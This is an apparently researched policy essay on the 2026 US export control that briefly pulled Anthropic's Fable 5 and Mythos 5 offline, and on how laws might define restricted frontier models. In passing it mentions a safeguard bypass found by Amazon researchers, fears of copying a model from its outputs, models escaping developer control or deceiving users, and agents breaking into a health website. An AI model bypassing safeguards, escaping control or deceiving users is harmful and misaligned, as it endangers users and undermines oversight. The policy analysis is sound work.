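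Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. This is plausible, since an official had told Axios that the model needed to stay "locked down", which suggests that the government didn't plan to keep it available to Americans. Whatever the intent, the order affected many more people in practice than it did on paper, because Anthropic could not tell which users were in the restricted category.

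### Whether it was the first export control on a model

The June order appears to have been the first export control on an AI model to take effect, and the first to cover access to a model as well as the model itself. The AI Diffusion Rule had earlier placed a control on model weights, which was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic but was not enforced. It was fair for Mayer Brown to call the June order unprecedented, and for a congressional letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, to call it "a significant new application of export control authorities".

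### The dispute over the trigger

Both sides agree that the episode began with Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about it. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

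The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials, who gave several reasons:

- **The safeguards had failed.** The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, says that officials showed Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".
- **Anthropic had behaved badly.** A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.
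- **The government needed time.** The official who wanted Fable 5 locked down said this should last until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks.

Each reason would set a different precedent. If failed safeguards were enough to justify the order, any model with a known bypass could be restricted. If the order was a response to Anthropic refusing a request, it is mainly a warning to companies, whatever their models can do. If the government needed time because a model was ahead of its defences, that would justify only a short suspension, which fits the eighteen days fairly well. But Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic had both fixed the reported bypass and made new commitments, which also fits the other two reasons.

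Some reports gave another reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The fear was that an adversary could copy the model by studying its outputs. That concern would fit a legal provision about foreign military intelligence. But Hoefer notes that the account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its statement of 12 June, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. The company concluded that the bypass had not given anyone access to the abilities that made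 Mythos 5 dangerous.

Anthropic ran the tests itself and stood to benefit from that result. Hoefer mentions some outside support, from a security researcher who had seen Amazon's work and considered it defensive research, and from a group of cybersecurity experts who urged the government to reverse the order. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

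Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The claim about the National Security Agency could still be true, since officials can ask another agency for its opinion without a formal review. But Kessler's testimony means that no other department had to agree before the models went offline.

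### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic's warning that this standard would halt new releases across the industry depends on its view that no developer can currently build safeguards that nobody can get around. If that view is correct, someone will eventually find a narrow bypass in every model, and a government that recalls a model for one narrow bypass could recall them all.

The conclusion follows if that was the standard, but the government never stated one. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July with a fix for the reported technique, although Anthropic expected people to find other techniques. OpenAI's next model reached the public soon afterwards. Officials therefore did not apply the standard Anthropic feared, at least not consistently. They may also have considered the model's ability reason enough to restrict it, even if, as Anthropic argued, Fable 5 added little to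 what attackers could already do with other models.

### Executive Order 14409 and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models. It requires national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then ask whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government early access to it. According to Federation of American Scientists staff, this access can begin up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners. That release may come before a public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

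Section 3(c) of the order says only that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, although the Federation of American Scientists reads it as forbidding such licensing. Lutnick based his letter on export law, so it did not formally contradict the order. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that the benchmark is what a mandatory system would need.

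OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, two weeks after the letter. At the government's request, it first gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, so the delay lasted about twelve days.

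The delay could be the first result of the June precedent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two cases as proof that the executive order had really created an involuntary approval system. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic, and Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the limited launch. But the review process already existed, and OpenAI described the request as part of its continuing work with the government, so it might have accepted the twelve-day delay without the threat. The letter probably made refusal less likely, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

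### The framework that nobody has published

The executive order called for a framework to govern the reviews, and the administration finished it by the beginning of August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a handful of technology firms and told them the framework would stay private. Other firms worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

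The secrecy makes it hard to see whether the framework restricts anything. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI did say it had submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive". The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, giving the hypothetical example of an administration that approves one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the other's.

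In early October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about the industry's influence on the framework, according to Semafor's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). A week later the text was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. The text appears to have still been unpublished in early December.

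By then the administration was also working on a separate accord with six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines they agreed on 3 December: each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern how companies supervise their models, and they don't give the government a way to stop a release.

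The reviews also depend on CAISI, which has been short of staff and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report published in Spanish by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. CAISI had no permanent director in November, and former officials said the government had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Such an agency may struggle to show that a model is more dangerous than those already on sale. Hoefer expects that difficulty to push governments towards restricting any model with a sensitive ability, because it is easier to show that a model has such an ability.

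### A licensing system in disguise?

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open licensing system. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale, must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers Congress has defined. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, without knowing what had made its model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Transformer also concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model but, unlike Londoño, it says some kind of licensing may be necessary.

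The government says the order dealt with one company's failure to respond to an urgent security problem. The order's short duration supports this account, as does the lack of any publicly known second letter. The lack of a second letter is weak evidence, though, because these letters are private unless somebody leaks them.

Londoño claims the case shows that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The facts don't quite support this, because Anthropic had not refused the tests. By its own account, it had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute in the weeks before launch, as part of thousands of hours of safeguard testing. Officials say it refused a request to pause or withdraw the model. The lesson for the next developer is that passing the tests gives no protection and that refusing a later request is risky.

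Unlike a licence holder, who can normally rely on the licence until the regulator revokes it for a stated reason, a developer that completes the American review gets nothing it can rely on. The system is more accurately described as a discretionary power to suspend models, with informal talks beforehand. The talks may still work like licensing for the few companies whose models could prompt a letter. The best test would be a developer releasing a comparable model against the government's wishes. If officials did nothing, the licensing interpretation would look much weaker, but no developer is known to have tried this since June.

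The quick withdrawal shows that officials can drop a restriction as easily as they impose one, as they did with several of the chip controls. But the government got security commitments in return for lifting a restriction on two models, which makes the same method more attractive next time. Other developers may think they would get gentler treatment than Anthropic, whose relations with the administration were fraught. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label the company a supply-chain risk.

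The order may have had more influence through its critics. Like Anthropic, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to act, and it suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Londoño dislikes pre-approval but also wants Congress to set clear limits by law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, developers' flagship products can be suspended with little notice. If Congress responds with a statute, the eighteen-day order will have helped create a permanent power to restrict models, though probably with better safeguards than Lutnick's letter had.

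### Responses abroad

No foreign government appears to have copied the order. Few could have, because an export control restricts domestic developers and most countries have no frontier developer. Britain or India could have banned Fable 5 from its own market, but a ban in June would have added nothing because British and Indian companies had just lost access to the model.

China is the clearest exception, since people abroad use its developers' models. But its draft export controls of October list kinds of technology, while Lutnick's letter named two products of one company. If Chinese officials took anything from the American order, it was the general idea of treating AI models as controlled exports.

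The order could affect allies such as Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter's wording covered British government testers like any other foreign persons. Conner asks whether the secret framework also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American developers would lose some of their best-funded outside testers.

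In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in the technology policy newsletter Technopolitik, analysed the American system with attention to access and "AI sovereignty". The term means a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign governments or companies. Reddy counts both the Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 delay as cases where the US government shaped the terms of a release. This is one analyst's work and does not represent Indian policy. There is little firm evidence that the Indian government, Britain or the EU changed course because of the order.

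Such a change would be hard to identify anyway, because India and the EU were already paying for domestic computing power and models before June 2026, and a new programme might have gone ahead without the order. The order did give them another reason to continue, because it showed that the United States could cut off a commercial model worldwide in one evening. A country that responds by building its own models has not copied the restriction, but it will have developers it could later restrict.

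## Ways to define a restricted category

In his June letter, Lutnick named two models without stating a criterion for choosing them, so other developers could not tell from it whether their models might be next. A lasting rule needs a criterion for which models it covers. Legislators have used the computation or money used for training, the model's abilities, its developer's size, and how people use the model. They can also let officials name models one at a time, as Lutnick did.

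### Training compute and cost

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, which is also California's wording. The test depends only on the amount of computing power used in training, so it applies whether or not the model is dangerous.

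Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. A common formula of the second kind is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token.

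Training a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. The European Union would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, but it is well below the American threshold of 10^26. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and the calculation should then count only that part. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

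The total computation also depends on what the law counts. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, list some of the difficulties in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). One is whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data. Another is whether to count a training run that crashed and had to restart. Two states with the same threshold could decide these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

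A compute threshold can also miss capable models, which is called under-inclusion. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. Such models do better when they use more computation while answering, and that computation doesn't count as training. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed later that month.

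Distillation is another way to get high capability from a small training run. Legislators can account for it by also counting the compute used to train the larger model. The EU does this when it decides whether a model is general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

A definition can also be over-inclusive, covering models that don't pose the risk. How much this matters depends on what happens to a model once it is covered. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argues that crossing a threshold should lead to more scrutiny of a model but should not by itself determine which rules apply. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends using compute as a filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage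 system in which compute determines which models are tested, and the test results determine whether developers may deploy them. The developer of a harmless model would then have to go through a round of testing but could still deploy the model, which a ban based on compute alone would prevent.

Legislators can combine a compute threshold with a second test and cover models that meet either one, or only models that meet both. SB 1047 went from the first approach to the second. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models above 10^26 operations, as well as models reasonably expected to perform as well as a model of that size from 2024. The final version replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test, which a model had to meet in addition to the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the first version guarded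 against missing efficient models and the second against covering cheap ones.

A cost test tends to raise the effective compute threshold over time. Suppose the cost threshold is $100 million, which at first buys 10^26 operations, and the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. After three years the same run costs about $34 million and is exempt, and a developer reaches the threshold only at about 2.9 × 10^26 operations.

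### How a fixed threshold widens

Without a cost test, a compute threshold covers more models each year even if nobody amends it. Suppose the model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is the largest so far, and that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. The time t, in years, until a run reaches 10^26 operations is

t = ln(10^26 / (3.6 × 10^25)) / ln 5 = 0.63

which is a little under eight months. After three years the largest run would use 4.5 × 10^27 operations. A model just above the threshold would then have about a forty-fifth of the leader's training compute, and few people would call it a frontier model.

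Growth between the two thresholds seems to have been slower than this. The first model Epoch AI recorded above 10^25 operations was GPT-4, from March 2023, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). The first above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Those dates are 23 months apart, whereas a tenfold increase would take about 17 months at fivefold annual growth. They suggest growth of about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the example would take ten months instead of eight. The estimate is crude because neither model landed exactly on a threshold.

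By June 2025, Epoch had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold had gone from covering one model to 33 in 27 months, with its wording unchanged. For the higher threshold, Maldonado cites an Epoch forecast of roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The known counts are well behind that forecast. Epoch estimates cited by CSIS put only three models above 10^26 by May 2026, so another 27 would have to pass the threshold in seven months to meet the forecast by the start of 2027, or in nineteen months to meet it by the end of that year. The counts are also uncertain. CSIS gives about 18 models above 10^25 in May 2026, fewer than the 33 Epoch had counted eleven months earlier, even though models that pass a threshold stay above it. The two counts probably differ in how firm an estimate must be before a model is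 included. Developers also don't always publish their training compute, so the true number above 10^26 may be higher than three. It is much clearer that the number of models above these thresholds is rising than how fast it is rising.

In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

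Legislators therefore have to decide who may move the threshold, and in which direction. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Under the FRONTIER Act, a senior Commerce Department official would have to review the compute threshold at least every two years, and could "by regulation increase" it but not lower it.

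A regulator that can only raise the threshold cannot use that power to widen the category. But if someone finds a way to get the same dangerous ability from a tenth of the compute, the regulator cannot respond, and Congress would have to pass another law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), which comments on a draft of the California report, proposes a compromise. The regulator could move the threshold either way, but the law would include a purpose clause, for example one that confines updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk.

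### Measured capability

Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write detailed technical conditions. Its main definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from using those abilities. That approach would put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same category, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

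A capability definition needs a test before anyone can apply it. The tester chooses a harm, such as a cyberattack, and devises tasks a model would have to do well to cause it. The tester then runs the model on those tasks, often with its safeguards off, and compares the results with a level fixed in advance. Leading developers already do this under their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 High in biology when it launched the model in August 2025.

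The company assigned that rating under its own policy. A government can turn an evaluation into a legal threshold by adopting a developer's levels, having a public institute run the tests, or writing its own benchmark, as Trump's order of June 2026 requires. But someone also has to state what follows from a given score. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests frontier models and that the United States has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to set their own risk thresholds, assess their models against them and follow the resulting framework. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements, but unless those prevented it, two companies could set different thresholds for the same ability.

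A capability threshold usually doesn't help in deciding whether to allow a training run, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought their models under the law.

Capability thresholds can also come to cover more models without being amended. A rule that covers every model able to find serious software flaws will cover next year's cheap models if they can all do it. SB 1047's alternative test could have widened in this way because it compared future models with the performance of a model of a fixed size in 2024.

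The EU avoids this by defining high-impact capabilities relative to other models, so a model has them only if it performs at least as well as the current leaders (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*). A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations may argue that it doesn't meet this definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also uses a relative definition, which covers a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

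A relative definition keeps the category small, since only a few models can be near the top at once. But a model can drop out when better models appear, even if it can still help an amateur make a pathogen. Relative definitions therefore suit rules about unfamiliar risks better than rules about a known danger.

The category could also depend on how well regulators understand a model. American chemicals law works somewhat like this, because a company needs permission to manufacture any substance missing from a government inventory of known ones. A new model would be restricted until officials understood it, although someone would still have to decide when they understood it well enough.

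### New abilities or any sensitive ability

A government that restricts models by capability must also choose what to compare them with. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. An incremental-risk test restricts a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. A capability-presence test restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whether or not other models have it.

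The June dispute depended partly on which test applied. Anthropic relied on an incremental-risk test when it argued that less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. That argument is irrelevant under a capability-presence test, because Fable 5 would still be able to find them.

The strongest argument for the incremental-risk test is that restricting a common ability greatly harms domestic companies and their customers but denies an adversary almost nothing, because an attacker who can't use one model can use another. The test also limits how far restrictions can spread. Suppose ten models can all write the same attack code. An incremental-risk test would restrict only the first, and only until a rival with the same ability became available. A capability-presence test would cover all ten and every later model that could do the same.

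The strongest argument for the capability-presence test is that governments can't take back an ability once it has spread. Proof that a model adds something new may come only after people have used the model to cause harm, and if the harm is irreversible, a government may reasonably refuse to wait for that proof.

The incremental-risk test can also fail when risk grows in small steps. Suppose an attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time with existing tools, and officials restrict any model that adds at least ten percentage points to the best available alternative. Five models then appear in turn, each adding eight points to the one before. Officials restrict none of them, yet the attacker's chance of success triples to 60 per cent. A capability-presence test that restricted any model allowing 50 per cent success would have applied to the fourth.

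Officials could avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed. In the example, if they compared every model with the original 20 per cent, they would restrict the second model, which brings the attacker to 36 per cent. The FRONTIER Act does something similar for information, excluding risks from what the public can already get "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could defend its model by pointing to a textbook with the same instructions, but not by pointing to a competitor's chatbot if that were the only other source. Anthropic's June defence would therefore be weaker under this bill, at least for information.

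The capability-presence test has some appeal for a restriction that officials can impose quickly and must soon review, because a mistake doesn't last long. The incremental-risk test with a fixed baseline seems better for a permanent rule, because it avoids the problem of small steps and doesn't restrict a model for repeating what anyone can look up.

### Size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers a developer that has spent "more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on research and development of advanced, general AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The law would then cover all of the company's frontier work, including its work on small models.

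Proponents of regulating AI developers rather than individual models argue partly from the weaknesses of compute thresholds, and partly from risks that no definition of a model would capture. A company might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a powerful training method. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. The company might also combine models that are harmless on their own in a way that makes them dangerous. Proponents compare AI developers with banks, which American regulators supervise as institutions because financial products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a sound product risky. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

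Companies also change more slowly than models do, so legislators would have to revise a spending threshold less often. Because the law would apply to a company, nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, however it chose to divide its products into models.

One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a split would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act's size test counts a developer "together with its affiliates". It requires AI development spending of at least $1 billion and revenue above $50 million, both over three years. The spending requirement averages about $333 million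 a year, a third of the sample threshold. Because the revenue requirement is low, the bill could treat a well-funded start-up as a large developer when California's law, which requires annual revenue above $500 million, would not.

The objection that a definition may leave out dangerous models is harder to answer. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that if many small firms could build models that help people make biological weapons, rules for large developers would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they say they have no very good answer for the rest.

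Arnold and Bernardo favored compute thresholds over developer-level ones three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan published their proposal. They argued that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, "not their creators". They also argued that training compute is still a useful measure even though models use computation when answering, because for any given amount of that computation, a model with more training compute tends to perform better.

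Developer size seems a good basis for duties to report, to keep models secure and to manage risk, since these depend on how a company runs itself. But size alone is a poor basis for a restriction, because a ban on releases by large developers would block even their weakest models and leave a small firm free to release a dangerous one. A restriction also needs a test of the model or the risk. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the government issue an emergency order only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending (Office of Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

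### Use

A use-based rule applies when someone does a particular thing with AI, whatever model they use. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied to AI systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking or opportunities such as employment. It would mostly have required risk plans and impact assessments rather than restricting uses. The EU's AI Act does ban some uses, including exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people.

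A rule that restricts how AI models are used may leave every model on the market and still affect many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that HB 1709 defined a decision so loosely that the bill might have covered a business that posted a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A rule against one precisely described use would burden far fewer people.

Use-based rules miss dangers that arise before anyone uses a model, such as theft of its weights. They also do little about a model that deceives its users, who generally can't detect the deception. Someone who plans a cyberattack is already breaking the law, so a second prohibition may not change much unless it also requires the model's developer to prevent the attack.

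### Listing by name

A list covers whichever models an official puts on it. The EU's AI Act allows this as an alternative to its general test, so a model can be classified as posing systemic risk "based on a decision of the Commission". The Commission must consider criteria including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Lutnick's letter also singled out two models, but without any published criteria.

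When a restriction lists specific models, developers whose models are not on the list know that it does not cover them today. The list also leaves out successors unless its wording includes them, so a developer could release a slightly changed version under a new name. Officials can respond by adding that version to the list or by covering "similar" models, but the word "similar" brings back the vagueness that the list was meant to avoid.

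A list of permitted models, by contrast, would restrict every model that officials haven't yet added, just as the chemicals inventory restricts unlisted chemicals. A list can therefore be the narrowest kind of rule or one of the broadest, depending on whether it names restricted or permitted models.

### Four criteria for comparing definitions

Arnold and Bernardo, whose comments the Institute for Law & AI published but did not endorse, suggest four criteria for a good definition. It should track the risk, resist circumvention, be clear to the people it binds, and either stay accurate over time or be easy to update. They apply the criteria mainly to compute, which they rate well on all but the last, flexibility. The entries below for developer size, use and listing follow from the arguments above and are more open to dispute.

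| Definition | Tracks risk | Resists circumvention | Clear | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or cost | Roughly | Fairly well, apart from distilled models | Yes, except near the threshold | Only if someone updates it |
| Capability | Closely, if the tests are good | Less well if developers test themselves | Often not until after training | Yes, if relative to other models |
| Developer size | Well for company-wide risks, poorly for single models | Well, if affiliates count together | Yes | Fairly, since companies change slowly |
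| Use | Well for known harms | Poorly against people already breaking the law | Only if the use is precise | Poorly for unforeseen uses |
| Listing | As well as officials judge | Poorly, unless successors count | Yes for models on the list | Yes, by a new decision |

No single definition does well on all four, which is a good reason to combine definitions. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. Maldonado would go further and have Congress direct CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities, with a process for updating it.

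The easier a definition is to update, the easier it is for officials to widen, which could allow restrictions to spread. Listing by name is the easiest to update and widen. The purpose clause and the one-way threshold both make a definition harder to widen, but also somewhat less flexible.

### Narrow in one respect, broad in another

A restriction can be narrow in which models or developers it covers, what officials must find before they can act, what conduct it forbids, or whom it denies access. Suppose one rule covers 60 models but lets officials block only those that pose an imminent risk, and only two do. Another rule covers five models but requires a licence for each, so it restricts more models than the first even though it covers fewer.

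The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn of 2026 resembles the first rule. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that it treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and quotes the technology investor David Sacks's complaint that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a power to block models that is much narrower than the bill's coverage. The government would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, and the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

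Sacks may be right that many start-ups will cross 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper. But Anthropic's published framework, on which the draft is based, would cover only companies that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft keeps those tests, it would exclude most start-ups for some time. More companies would meet them as the industry grew, unless someone raised the dollar amounts.

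Lutnick's letter took the opposite approach to Anthropic's draft. It covered only two models, but it barred every foreign person from them for any purpose and did not require the government to meet any standard of risk.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria from the bill, including the capacity to access secured computer systems without authorisation. If that capacity were enough by itself, the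 ban could already apply to agents like those that got into the Australian health website. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written its rules, so its immediate effect would be far broader than a ban on extremely capable systems.

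## Whether narrower definitions spread less

Defining the restricted category narrowly might keep a restriction from growing, but it might also make the restriction easier for other governments to copy. The evidence on these two effects comes from different fields. Psychologists have studied how people extend a category to new cases, which bears on whether a rule grows broader, while political scientists have mostly counted how many governments adopt a rule.

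### What the next case would be

A precise definition gives later officials less room to extend a restriction to other models. If a law restricts models that pose "serious risks", an official who wants to restrict another model only has to call its risks serious. If the law instead restricts models that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the official needs either a test result showing that the model can do this or an amendment, which opponents can see and fight.

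A restriction based on one rare danger should also be harder to extend to other abilities by analogy. Very little that people want from a model resembles instructions for a nerve agent, whereas writing attack code resembles finding security flaws, which is part of ordinary programming.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, asked when it is rational to find slippery-slope arguments convincing, although philosophers have often treated them as fallacies. The Bayesian view treats beliefs as probabilities that people revise as evidence arrives. On this view, a slippery-slope argument is stronger when the first step makes a bad outcome more probable.

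Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, proposed that one step might make the next more probable because people redraw the boundary of a category when they admit a new member. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*, gave the example that someone who moves cannabis into the category of legal drugs becomes more likely to put cocaine there too.

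In the experiments by Corner and colleagues, people judged how strong various slippery-slope arguments were:

- **Experiment 1** tested whether probability matters to these judgments, and found that it had a robust effect.
- **Experiments 2 and 2A** tested the role of categories. Arguments were stronger when the items at the two ends of the slope were similar and people classified them together.
- **Experiment 3** was correlational. The more confident people were in their classifications, the stronger they found the argument, and the size of this relationship depended on how similar the two ends were.

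In the case of AI, suppose officials score models from 0 to 100 on cyberattack ability and consider anything above 80 dangerous. They then restrict a model that scores 70, perhaps because of a scandal. If they widen the dangerous category to include it, a model that scores 68 looks borderline, although nobody would have worried about it before. A model that scores 20 still looks harmless.

In this account, the spread of a restriction depends on how similar the models outside it are to those inside, not on how precisely it is defined. A threshold of 10^26 operations is very precise, but a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 is practically the same as one just above the line. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect a compute threshold to hold by itself, and more reason to expect a category to hold if its members differ greatly from everything outside it. Precision does help in another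 way, because officials have to amend a precise rule openly to extend it. American officials still did so when chipmakers designed around the exact limits of 2022.

The participants judged arguments, and none of the experiments involved officials extending a rule. If officials classify things as other people do, the slippery slope is real as well as persuasive, which is roughly what Corner and colleagues mean when they conclude that such arguments may have an objective basis. But there is little other research to check this against. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) identifies only a few lines of empirical research on slippery-slope thinking, one of which found that people's judgments also depend on who is making the argument.

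### A line that people can defend together

Around 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't negotiate openly often settle on an option that stands out, such as a round number or a river. He called these options focal points. One of his examples was not using poison gas in war. Both sides can recognise a limit of no gas, whereas a limit of "some gas" would require them to agree on how much and where. Later writers have applied the idea to slippery slopes, using the term "Schelling fence" for a boundary that people agree in advance to defend.

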